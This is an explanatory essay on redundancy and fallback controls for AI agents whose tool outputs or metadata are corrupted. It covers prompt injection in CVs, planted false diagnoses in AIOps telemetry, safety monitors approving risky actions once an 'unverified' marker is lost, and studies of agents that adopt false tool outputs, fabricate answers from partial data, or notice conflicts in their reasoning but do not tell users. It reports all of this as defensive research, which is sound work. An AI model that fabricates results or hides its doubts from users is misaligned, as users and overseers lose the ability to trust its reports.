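# Fallback Controls and Redundancy When an AI System's Trusted Signals Are Corrupted

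## What a trusted signal is, and what redundancy and fallback do

AI systems in everyday use act on data they did not produce. A shopping assistant takes prices from a web page, a warehouse robot takes a distance from a sensor, and an accounting program takes a supplier's bank details from a database. If the data is false, the system can do exactly what its designers asked and still get the wrong result. Engineers guard against this with redundancy, which is having more than one way to obtain the same fact, and with fallbacks, which are simpler or safer behaviors the system switches to when it can no longer rely on a fact.

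### Signals, metadata and tool outputs

A signal is any data that a system gets from outside the model and uses to decide what to do. One example is the temperature reading that makes a thermostat start the boiler.

A trusted signal is one that the system acts on without checking it against anything else. Someone who leaves for the station by the kitchen clock, without checking a phone, is treating the clock as a trusted signal. "Trusted" describes how the system uses the signal, not whether the signal deserves trust. The clock may keep good time for ten years, and the missing check does no harm until the battery runs down.

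Metadata is data that describes other data or a tool. Examples include the date a phone attaches to a photograph, a source label, the definition of a spreadsheet column, and the short description of a tool's purpose given to an AI model. Systems often use metadata to decide what else to rely on, which makes errors in it easy to miss. Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that language models choose between tools based entirely on the tools' text descriptions. Some of their edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models used that tool over its competitors.

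A tool output is whatever a search engine, database, program or other agent returns when an AI agent calls it, for example the opening hours returned when an assistant looks up a pharmacy.

### How a signal enters an agent

An AI agent consists of a language model, some tools, and a program that runs them in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt, and sends the longer prompt back to the model. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user without requesting another tool call. A single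 user request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the prompt for each later exchange includes the history of earlier ones.

By the tenth step, the model is working from one long text that holds its instructions, the user's words and nine tool outputs. The program labels each item with a role to indicate how much weight it should carry. But David C (2025), in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that a language model has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far. Anything in that text can therefore influence the next step, including a wrong figure from step two, which appears in the same form as the right ones. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) describes how corrupted evidence can enter early in a run and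 spread without challenge. In its experiments, which corrupted one output and left all later tool calls uncorrupted, most of the runs that the researchers judged still reached the correct answer. A fault that persists across calls leaves less room for such recovery.

A tool output can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with anything. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) note that search tools may combine several sources into an answer, sub-agents (models to which an agent delegates part of a task) write reports, and code executors run model-written programs. A mistake at any of these points reaches the agent as an ordinary, plausible result, and agents often pass it on. When the researchers planted plausible false answers in web search results, 14 models adopted them at an average rate of 68.0%.

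### The invoice example

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent pays 50 invoices an hour, averaging $4,000 each, for a total of about $200,000 an hour. For each invoice, the agent looks up the supplier's account number in a database and pays if the record has a label that reads "bank details verified". The label is there because someone in the accounts department once confirmed the number, perhaps by telephone.

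One night a faulty synchronisation job, which copies records from one of the company's systems to another, replaces the suppliers' account numbers but leaves the labels intact. The new numbers are correctly formatted but wrong for these suppliers. In the morning the database responds to every query as usual, and the agent starts making payments.

The account number and the label are both trusted signals, and the label is arguably more dangerous. It records that somebody checked a different number, which is no longer in the database, yet it looks like a safeguard on the current one.

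### Accidents, attacks and silent failures

Corruption is any change that makes a signal false, whether by accident or by design. Poisoning is deliberate corruption. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), an essay by the security writer Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer, classifies both as failures of "input integrity", meaning the quality and authenticity of the data that enters a system. Its examples include an accidental failure in the Boeing 737 MAX, where faulty sensor data caused an automated flight-control system to push the nose down repeatedly, leading to a fatal crash in 2018. They also include a deliberate deception, in which criminals clone the voice of a relative and ask the victim for money.

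The agent in the invoice example may be unable to tell an accident from an attack. A fraudster with access to the database could have changed the same account numbers and left the same labels. The difference still matters when designing defences, because a control that catches nearly all accidents may do very little against someone who knows how it works. An attacker can study the checks, choose a false value that passes them, and alter a single record just before a large invoice falls due. An accident may affect thousands of records at once, but it does not adapt to the checks.

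Failures also differ in whether they produce an error message. *Tools Fail* (2024) illustrates this with a calculator. If a model sends the calculator a badly formed input, the calculator returns an error message that the model can use to correct its request. If the calculator itself is broken, it returns a wrong number for a valid input, with no error message. This is a silent failure, in which the false result looks like a normal one.

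*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) gives a more exact definition. A tool *f* receives an input *x* and returns *o* = *f*(*x*), but the agent receives an altered output *õ* instead. The poisoning is silent when *õ* keeps the expected interface, reports that the tool ran successfully, and is relevant enough to support a plausible answer. In the paper's example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The source table lists Store B at $450,000, but the agent receives Store A at $450,000. The amount is positive, within a reasonable range, and correct. Only its pairing with a store is wrong, so no test of the number alone will find the fault. The agent needs evidence that ties the number to the right store. The invoice example has the same structure because each account number is valid but appears beside the wrong supplier.

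### False data and planted instructions

Much public discussion of corrupted inputs to AI systems concerns prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that a model will process. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides text in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview, and the model follows this text as though it came from the recruiter.

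The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, gives tool outputs no authority by default, so a model should treat any instruction inside them as information and not as an order. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contains much the same rule for the Claude models. These rules don't cover a false account number, because it is not an instruction. An agent that resisted every planted command would still send the company's money to the wrong account, because the company's order to pay was genuine.

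The guidance on false facts is looser, probably because it has to be. Anthropic writes that Claude might reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, and should be more sceptical of unreliable websites. This seems right as a default, since an agent that doubted every database lookup would get very little done. But it is weak protection against a silent failure, because the agent has no clear evidence of a fault. OpenAI advises developers to give the model enough information about each tool to judge how trustworthy it is. This metadata can also go out of date, as the "bank details verified" label did.

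The remedies differ too. Against prompt injection, David C recommends safeguards outside the model that constrain what the whole system can do. One version limits the model to an outside party's privileges while it processes that party's text. This probably would not help the company, because the payment agent needs the power to pay and used it for its intended purpose. A cap on total payments would limit the loss but would not correct the account numbers.

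False data and planted commands overlap, since an attacker can put both in the same document. They are still worth separating, as Tao and Yin do when they alter the evidence a tool returns but leave the agent's objective alone. From here on, the main subject is false data, because a system that relies on it can do harm even while following its orders faithfully.

### Four lines of defence

Defences against a false signal can be ordered from those the system can apply to the signal alone to those that need a person's time.

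1. Check the signal itself. The payment software can test whether the account number has the right format, and whether it changed overnight. It can also ask for proof of where a value came from: Schneier on Security recommends authenticating data sources and signing sensor data cryptographically.
2. Compare the signal with others. Cross-verification means setting a signal against evidence from another route before acting on it. The agent could compare the account number in the database with the one printed on the invoice, or with the account that received last month's payment. This is where redundancy does its work.
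3. Switch to a fallback. If the numbers disagree, the agent could pay only the suppliers whose details match the last successful payment and hold everything else.
4. Escalate to a person. Escalation hands over the decision together with the evidence needed to make it, which here would include the old number, the new number and the time of the change.

A simple fallback can be worth having. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) compares agents that receive faithful tool results, misleading results through the same interface, or no task evidence at all. Agents that benefited from faithful results could do worse with persistently misleading ones than with no evidence. When answering questions, an agent is therefore sometimes better off ignoring the tool. This fallback doesn't work for payments. A language model can probably name the capital of Peru without a search engine, but it can't provide a supplier's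 bank details on its own, so the fallback has to be either using older data or waiting.

Comparing a signal with another source helps only if that source is sound. A check is independent if whatever corrupted the signal would not also corrupt the check. The "bank details verified" label fails this test because the synchronisation made it false by replacing the number, even though the label itself did not change. Querying the database a second time also fails. Tao and Yin warn that extra tool calls do not establish recovery, since an agent may consult the same unreliable source again. A second database would not help either if the same synchronisation feeds it, which is an example of what engineers call common-cause failure. A call to the supplier, on a telephone number from the signed contract, would be independent of the night's fault.

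Whether one signal is independent of another depends on the cause of the corruption. Last month's payment record is a good check on a fault from last night, but it doesn't help catch a fraudster who got false details into the system a year ago, because last month's payment also went to the fraudster.

The remaining choice is what to do when a check cannot finish, for example because nobody at the supplier answers the phone. A system that carries on regardless is fail-open, and one that stops is fail-closed. Neither setting is safe in general. When the power fails, an electronic lock on a fire exit should release, but the lock on a vault should hold. If the payment agent fails open, the company risks $4,000 on an average invoice each time the missing check would have found an error. If it fails closed, up to 50 invoices an hour pile up, and suppliers who did nothing wrong wait for their money.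 Stopping can be very expensive. Schneier on Security notes that in 2023 the US Federal Aviation Administration had to halt all departing flights in the country because of one corrupted database file.

In the company's current setup, the agent never faces the choice between the two, because it reads the label and pays without starting a check that could fail to finish.

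## How one false signal becomes a large failure

In the invoice example, a single payment to the wrong account costs the company about $4,000, which it could probably absorb. The loss becomes serious because the agent repeats the error all day and nothing in its normal work interrupts it.

### The chain of propagation

Suppose the agent starts work at 9 a.m., a few hours after the faulty synchronisation. The false numbers then go through five steps.

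1. Acceptance. The agent reads the account number and the "bank details verified" label, and checks neither.
2. Copying. The agent writes the number into the day's payment file and into the notes it keeps on each supplier, which later runs will read.
3. Loss of status. The synchronisation log shows that the number changed overnight and that nobody has confirmed the new one. The agent's notes contain only the supplier, the account number and the word "verified".
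4. Repeated action. The agent pays 50 invoices an hour from these records.
5. Late discovery. No payment produces an error message, so the first person to notice may be a supplier chasing an unpaid invoice.

A check can stop the error from spreading at any step, but a later check leaves more to repair. At nine o'clock, correcting the database is enough. By the afternoon, the false numbers are also in the payment file and the agent's notes, which have to be corrected separately.

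A simple formula gives the amount at risk:

exposure = actions per hour × loss per action × hours to detection

If somebody discovers the fault at three in the afternoon, after six hours, the exposure is 50 × $4,000 × 6 = $1.2 million, spread over 300 payments. If the company learns of it only when suppliers complain, after five eight-hour working days, the exposure is 50 × $4,000 × 40 = $8 million. A check that found the fault within 15 minutes would limit the exposure to $50,000. A clerk paying five invoices an hour from the same records would put $120,000 at risk in six hours, a tenth of the agent's exposure.

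The formula assumes that every payment goes astray and that the company recovers nothing. If only a share *q* of the payments go astray, and the company recovers a share *r* of that money, the loss is exposure × *q* × (1 − *r*). If every payment goes astray and the company recovers 40%, the loss falls from $1.2 million to $720,000. The formula also counts payments only until detection, but the agent keeps paying until somebody works out what is wrong and turns it off.

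### Accepting a false explanation

Some companies use AI agents to look after their computer systems, a practice called AIOps (AI for IT operations). When an alarm goes off, the agent reads the system's telemetry (logs, performance measurements and records of how requests moved through the system). It names a cause and proposes or carries out a repair. Telemetry often contains text from outsiders, because software records what visitors send it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a 2026 paper on controls for such agents, therefore treats telemetry as a channel that an adversary can write to.

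Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether an outsider with no privileged access could use this channel to plant a false diagnosis and a harmful repair that seemed to follow from it. They combined three test applications, two agent designs, two OpenAI models and three harmful repairs, one of which downgraded a service to a version with known security flaws. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, for 180 trials. Another model judged whether the agent's repair matched the planted one, and the researchers found no mistakes in the 20 judgements they checked by hand.

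The attack succeeded in 90% of trials on average, with rates of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1, so newer models may well resist better. The versions tested are now old (August 2024 and April 2025), so the 90% is not a good estimate for current agents.

The agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text did not mention, and included it in its report. A person reviewing that report would see a false cause supported by correct facts about the company's system, which makes the error harder to catch than it was in the raw log.

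The researchers also replaced the false diagnosis with ten standard prompt-injection commands, in the set-up that had been easiest to attack. None of the commands worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of runs. At least in this set-up, the agent was more vulnerable to false information than to injected commands.

Their proposed defence, AIOpsShield, removes outsiders' text before the agent reads it. During set-up, the tool sends a harmless marker through the application's public entry points and finds the telemetry fields where it appears. In operation, it replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels such as "User#12". When the researchers repeated the attacks with AIOpsShield running, none succeeded. They acknowledge that the tool can miss a field during set-up, some telemetry may lack the regular structure it needs, and an attacker who can corrupt the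 agent's tools or other sources can bypass it. It also wouldn't help if a monitor broke and wrote false readings into fields no outsider had touched.

AIOpsShield filters the evidence but does not test the diagnosis. The missing independent check was probably a trial of the repair on an isolated copy of the system. The errors should have continued there, because the planted repair had nothing to do with their cause. That result would have stopped the failure after the diagnosis was accepted but before any action on the live system.

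People can also accept a stale signal from an AI tool when no attacker is involved. In March 2026, Amazon responded to press reports about outages on its retail site by saying that one incident involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Checking the advice against the current state of the live system, or with the team responsible for that system, would have stopped the failure before the engineer made the change.

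The background is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Financial Times* saw an internal document that initially named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting the document was written for. Amazon maintains that only one of the incidents it reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. Amazon gives no duration or cost for the outage, and it has an obvious interest in the account it gives. The case shows that a stale page can reach a live system through an AI tool, but it is weak evidence about how much harm that does.

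### Copying a false file across a network

Cloudflare's network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. It uses a machine-learning model to score each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The model works from a "feature file", which lists the traits to look at. Prince (2025) explains in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* that a database query rebuilt this file every five minutes and that Cloudflare then sent it to every machine on its network.

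At 11:05 UTC that day, Cloudflare changed the database's permissions so that users could see metadata about more tables. The query selected columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned duplicates. The metadata described the database accurately, but the duplicates made the list of features in the resulting file wrong. The file normally held about 60 features, and the bad version exceeded 200, the most that the software on the receiving machines would accept.

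Cloudflare was running two versions of that software, and the false file caused both to fail. The newer version crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older one reported no error but gave all traffic a bot score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real visitors.

Cloudflare did not compare each new file with the last good one before distributing it. This check would have been independent of the fault because Cloudflare had produced the earlier file before the permissions changed. The file had been a fixed size until that morning, so even counting its rows would have revealed the change. The check would have stopped the failure before the bad file was copied beyond its original location.

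Cloudflare's 200-feature limit was a check, but it applied on the receiving machines, after the file had spread, and the newer software had no fallback when a file exceeded it. Prince's list of remedies includes treating files that Cloudflare generates with the same suspicion as files from its users.

### Losing the word "unverified"

A system can also lose the information that a signal needs checking. This happens easily when agents hand work to one another. One agent proposes an action, another summarises the proposal, and a memory component stores a shorter version. A safety monitor, here a model that approves or refuses actions, then decides from whatever text is left.

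Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured the effect of losing that information on the monitor's decision. The main experiment used 40 actions that would be legitimate with authorisation and risky without it, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. In one condition, the monitor read a note marked "(UNVERIFIED)" in which another agent asserted that the action was authorised. In another, the note stated only that the action was authorised. Hu defines the status-loss effect as

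Δ = *p*(lost) − *p*(visible)

where *p*(visible) is the approval rate with the warning and *p*(lost) is the rate without it. These are the results for five of the eleven monitors:

| Monitor | Warning present | Warning removed | Marked "VERIFIED" | Δ, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 54.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 88.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% | 92.5 |
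| GPT-4o-mini | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% | 51.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

A claim with no status had about as much effect on the first four monitors as a claim marked as verified. Mistral-7B approved everything, so the warning made no difference. Hu found a clear response to the warning in only five of the eleven monitors.

A warning that a note is unverified often disappears without an attacker. When Hu gave notes with this warning to ordinary summarising models, they lost it in 10–13% of their outputs. Models that compressed notes for memory lost it in 36–90%. In a full pipeline with a summariser, a memory component and a monitor, three monitors approved 57–81% of the risky actions, compared with 0–5% when the warning was intact.

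Preserving the wording does not solve the problem. A better summariser did so in 98% of cases, yet two monitors still approved 43–48% of the risky actions. Its summaries tended to state that the action was authorised and add at the end that verification was unavailable. Hu also instructed the monitors to accept only verified authorisation. This instruction removed the effect in two models, increased it in a third, and made a fourth refuse many legitimate requests.

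Even where the warning worked, monitors that saw it in the pipeline experiment also rejected 47–100% of the safe requests. They became more cautious in general but no better at telling safe requests from risky ones. The results also come mostly from models with at most 14 billion parameters, and they concern claims about permission. Claims about facts, such as account numbers, probably lose their status in the same way, but Hu did not test this.

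Hu proposes storing a claim's verification status in a separate attached data field, which the monitor would read before approving anything, but has not built or tested a complete version. In the invoice example, the field would record which account number somebody had confirmed and would lapse when the number changed. This would stop the failure at the step where the verification status gets lost, but somebody would still have to call the supplier to confirm the new number. The monitor in Hu's experiments likewise needs an independent check, such as one against the company's own access records.

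### Acting repeatedly on one sensor

MCAS, the automated system involved in the 2018 Boeing 737 MAX crash, lowered the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) became too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* explains that the safety analysis classed MCAS as non-hazardous, and that Boeing had used a single sensor for other functions in that class without trouble.

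Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 with a faulty left sensor. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), states that the two sensors already differed by about 21° during the take-off run, and that nothing in the cockpit showed the difference. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

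The exposure formula fits this case badly because it adds up separate losses, whereas here each action made the next one harder to survive. The captain kept control for a time by countering each MCAS command with nose-up trim, an adjustment of the tail that relieves the force on the controls. As he handed over to the first officer, one eight-second activation moved the trim from 5.4 to 3.4 units. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, and more activations followed. By the end, the force on the control column had reached 46 kg. All 189 people on board died, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's notice *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* reports that a similar malfunction killed 157 people in Ethiopia five months later.

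MCAS lacked an independent check that compared the two sensors before it moved anything. Two sensors can't show which one is wrong, but a 21° disagreement is reason enough to keep an automatic function off. The aircraft already had both readings, and comparing them would have kept MCAS from accepting the false signal.

The certified design of the Boeing 737 MAX included an alert telling pilots that the angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not selected. Boeing later reviewed the missing alert, decided it was not a safety issue, and left the correction for the next software update.

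The missing message also affected maintenance. The same aircraft had shown the same problem on its previous flight. The captain of that flight reported speed and altitude warnings, but not that he had trimmed by hand for most of the flight. The engineer in Jakarta therefore followed procedures for speed and altitude faults, which did not require a test of the angle-of-attack values. KNKT concludes that the procedure for a sensor disagreement would have found the fault. Much as in Hu's pipeline, the handover left out information needed for the next decision.

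During the accident flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, perhaps because the crew no longer trusted their instruments. The altitude on a controller's display comes from the aircraft's own transmission, so the answer did not give the crew an independent check.

### Other causes of the damage

The missing sensor comparison was enough to start the emergency on both Lion Air flights, but the outcome also depended on what the pilots knew and did. The same aircraft flew both times with the same faulty sensor. On the first flight, the crew switched off the electric trim system, which stopped the nose-down commands, and landed safely. On the second, the crew did not identify the problem, and the aircraft crashed. KNKT notes that neither the flight manuals nor the crew's training covered MCAS.

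The official findings fit this reading. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators listed reliance on a single sensor as one of nine contributing factors, which they defined as factors whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. When the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, reviewed the aircraft, it put the single sensor first in its list of safety issues, followed by the repeated commands, how far MCAS could move the trim, and how crews recognised and responded to the fault. According to AVweb's *737 MAX*, the required changes made MCAS use both sensors and limited its nose-down commands. The limit would help even if a false reading got past the comparison between sensors.

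Slow diagnosis and fast rollout are the main alternative explanations for the Cloudflare outage. The first errors appeared at 11:28, and an automated test detected the problem at 11:31. By 13:37 the team was confident that the feature file was the trigger, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30. Of the 182 minutes from the first errors to that recovery, detection took 3, diagnosis 126, and repair 53. If diagnosis had taken ten minutes, the main outage would have lasted about 66 minutes. Exposure estimates should therefore count the hours until the harm stops.

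Diagnosis was slow partly because the fault came and went. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so the query sometimes ran on a part that still produced good files, and the network recovered for a few minutes before failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which the company hosts outside its network, also went down by coincidence, and the team suspected an attack. Better records can shorten this kind of search. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a diagnostic system that divides the search for a cause into four logged stages, so engineers can find the stage that failed and rerun the work from there with a fix.

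Rollout speed probably mattered as much. If Cloudflare had sent the file to 1% of its machines first and waited for the results, the bad file would have disrupted only a small part of the network, and errors on only those machines would have pointed to the file. Testing the file this way doesn't require anyone to predict what a bad file will look like. But it delays the rollout, and Prince argues that the file must go out quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

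On 5 December 2025, Cloudflare had another outage, lasting about 25 minutes, after it changed its configuration to protect customers from a newly found software vulnerability. A check on the bot-detection file would not have prevented it. Two incidents are limited evidence, but they suggest that Cloudflare's wider weakness was how it released changes. A check on the file would have prevented the November outage, while a slower rollout or quicker diagnosis would only have made it smaller. But those two measures would also help with faults that nobody had thought to check for.

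Amazon also described a containment problem in its own outage, saying that its systems let an engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. If that is right, checking the wiki page would have prevented this mistake, but the next wrong change could have spread just as far, whether or not an AI tool had suggested it.

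## Whether AI agents notice false tool outputs

Experiments with planted faults suggest that agents usually react when a tool output is visibly broken, but much less often when a faulty output looks normal. The payment agent in the invoice example pays without checking anything, and a more capable agent might also accept the changed account number.

*Tools Fail*, the 2024 study with the broken calculator, examined whether language models notice false tool outputs. Later studies examined the same question in agents that decide which tools to call and how often.

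### Measuring reliance on a false output

Yang and colleagues use two measures. The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent that received a false tool output puts it in its final answer:

adoption rate = runs whose final answer contains the false content ÷ runs in which a tool returned it

A high adoption rate could mean only that the model didn't know the answers. The override rate is therefore the adoption rate on questions the model can answer without the tool. The researchers asked each question three times with no tool and counted it as known if the model was right at least twice. If a model knows the answers to 200 questions, receives a false output for each, and repeats 80 of those outputs, its override rate is 40%.

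They tested 14 models with three tools:

- Web search. The agents answered 418 factual questions. A language model rewrote the search results to support a plausible wrong answer, such as Olaf Scholz, a former German chancellor, as the current one.
- Sub-agent. The agents summarised papers and novels using another model's five-sentence summaries, in which the researchers had replaced one main claim.
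- Code executor. The agents solved 300 arithmetic problems. Their code ran properly, but the researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

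These are averages, and no model resisted false outputs from all three tools. Muse Glimmer 30B adopted only 4.9% of the false numbers from the code executor but 67.7% of the false search answers, so a good result with one tool is weak evidence that a model will do well with another.

Agents rejected many errors that were easy to see. They adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that had the right sign, but 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. They adopted 13.0% of the wrong sums and 57.1% of the wrong logarithms, which are harder to check by eye. In the search test, the adoption rate fell to 12.6% when the planted answer belonged to an unrelated question, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor.

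Stronger models did somewhat better. On 90 of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 had adoption rates of 49–59% and override rates of 33–40%. The sample is small (the 95% interval for Claude Sonnet 5's override rate runs from 14% to 55%), and the researchers did not test these models with the other two tools.

A false output has more chances to cause errors in a longer task. Six models attempted 54 problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. They got about 98% right with correct outputs and 20–26% when both tools returned false ones. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents that pass results from one tool to the next, found that silent errors cut task success to roughly half. The agents also had more trouble with these errors than with matched failures that produced an error message.

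### Whether agents should trust their tools anyway

One could reasonably object to treating adoption as a fault. Agents use tools to get information the model lacks, such as using a search engine to find news from after the model's training ended. On this view, a well-designed agent should have a high adoption rate, and the tool is at fault for a false answer.

The study's figures give this some support. For six of the models, correct search results raised average accuracy from about 53% to 94%. Even if these models got every question wrong when the search results were false, they would still do better with search than without it as long as the results were right more than about 56% of the time (53 ÷ 94). The same calculation for arithmetic gives 86%. Most tools a company would consider using are probably more reliable than that, so trusting them by default makes sense, at least where all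 mistakes are about equally harmful.

The override rate partly addresses the objection, because it counts cases in which a model had a correct answer and gave it up. The rate was 53.9% even for facts that never change. Without a tool, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named Albert II after reading the altered search results. A model might reasonably defer to a search result that names a new chancellor, because it may not be able to tell which of its facts are out of date, but that doesn't explain the errors about unchanging facts.

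The design of the tests may also have raised the rates. In the search test, every result relevant to the answer was rewritten, so the agent saw no source that disagreed, and the results of another search would have been rewritten too. In the arithmetic test, the prompt told the agent to use the tool. When the researchers gave six models the same wrong numbers but attributed them to the user, adoption fell from 40.2% to 1.8%. The models could evidently do much of the arithmetic but deferred to the code executor. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because the models had no tool to call in the second version.

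The objection is weakest against telling the user about a discrepancy, because an agent can follow its tool and still mention that its own calculation gave a different result.

### Doubts that the user never sees

Agents rarely warned the user when they repeated false content. Across the search and arithmetic tests, 4.2% of the answers that repeated it included a warning. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

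In many cases the model had noticed a problem. In the arithmetic runs where two Qwen models with fully available reasoning adopted a false number, their reasoning mentioned some conflict in 88% and 96% of runs and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. The smaller model, Qwen3-30B-Think, did not warn the user in any of its 355 such runs.

The figures for conflicts probably overstate real doubt because they include remarks about rounding and formatting. Reasoning that contained the right answer is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's reasoning summaries for two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% and 14% of such runs, but summaries can omit doubts.

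One explanation is that agents assume the user wants an answer whatever happens. Yang and colleagues' prompts required every response to end with a final answer in a set format. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested what agents do when a warning accompanies a suspect result. The agents' stated confidence dropped and many mentioned the warning, but most still gave a number. A short prompt that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%. If this holds more widely, explicitly allowing agents to decline is one of the easiest improvements available, though they would still need a warning that the result is suspect.

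*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured whether agents noticed a fault separately from what they did next. Six models worked on 24 multi-step tasks across 1,920 trials, most of which were designed to introduce one fault. Another model judged whether the agent's next message treated the tool output as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. But they also did so in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault, so the wrong values raised the rate by only 32 percentage points.

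Kraishan also found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, noticed faults 9.3 points less often than ordinary versions of the same models. This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that the reasoning versions of two Qwen models adopted fewer plausible false outputs from every tool, but the two studies measured different things. Kraishan's judge saw what the agent said next, so it may have missed doubts the agent expressed only in its reasoning.

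### Partial data and denied access

The false outputs described so far have mostly been complete answers with the wrong content, but a tool can also return too little. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) compared this failure with other kinds. The agents worked with real files and file permissions, real databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. Each of the 30 tasks needed between two and seven tool calls and had another way to reach the answer if one tool failed.

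The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2,100 runs with a planned fault. They sorted the results into correct answers, fabrications (answers that state a wrong or unsupported value) and honest failures (answers that report the data as unavailable or give no result).

| Fault | What the agent receives | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
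| Partial success | Incomplete data, with no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Damaged data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | An error after a long wait | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | An error from the server | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | A refusal from the server | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
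| Program error | An error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | A message that the item is missing | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | An error from the database | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Every model fabricated the most when it received partial data. In one run, an agent asked for a company's total revenue received half of the rows, added them up and reported $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The addition was right and every row was genuine, so nothing in the data indicated a problem. When an agent couldn't open the file, it had no rows to add, and in most of these runs it said that it couldn't open the file.

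Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts the faulty data the first time it sees it and builds on it. The runs don't support the alternative explanation that agents make things up after repeated failures. Among runs with persistent faults, agents fabricated in 7.0% of those where they retried a visibly failing call at least three times, and in 20.7% of those where they retried at most once. The second figure includes runs with partial data, where there was no visible failure to retry, so the gap partly reflects the type of fault.

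A further test varied only what the tool returned, keeping the tool and the moment of failure the same. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs with misleading partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with a refusal. This is the study's best evidence that the content itself causes the difference. It also suggests that part of the 38.3% has other causes, since the definition of fabrication includes ordinary mistakes.

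The 38.3% may still be too low for data that really was incomplete, because in 84 of the 307 runs with the partial-data fault, the fault changed nothing. In some of these runs, for example, the database had returned only one row.

In the paper's data, the type of fault explains only about 6% of the variation in fabrication, and the model about 4%. This supports the paper's argument that the type of fault matters more, but the choice of model still makes a practical difference. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of its runs overall and Llama-3.1-8B in 25.9%, though DeepSeek-V4's rate rose to 27.2% with partial data.

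### Mistakes in the agent's own request

A working tool can also return a misleading output if it receives the wrong request. *Evaluating Tool-Using Language Agents* (2026) introduces AgentProp-Bench, which changes one value in an agent's tool call before the tool runs. If the agent asks for the weather in London, the tool might receive "Manchester" and return an accurate report for the wrong city.

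Across nine models, the change had a visible effect in 158 runs, and a panel of three language models judged the final answer wrong in 123 of them (78%). The panel was stricter than a human judge, accepting 25 of 100 sample answers while the human accepted 38. After correcting for this, the paper estimates the chance of a wrong final answer at about 62%.

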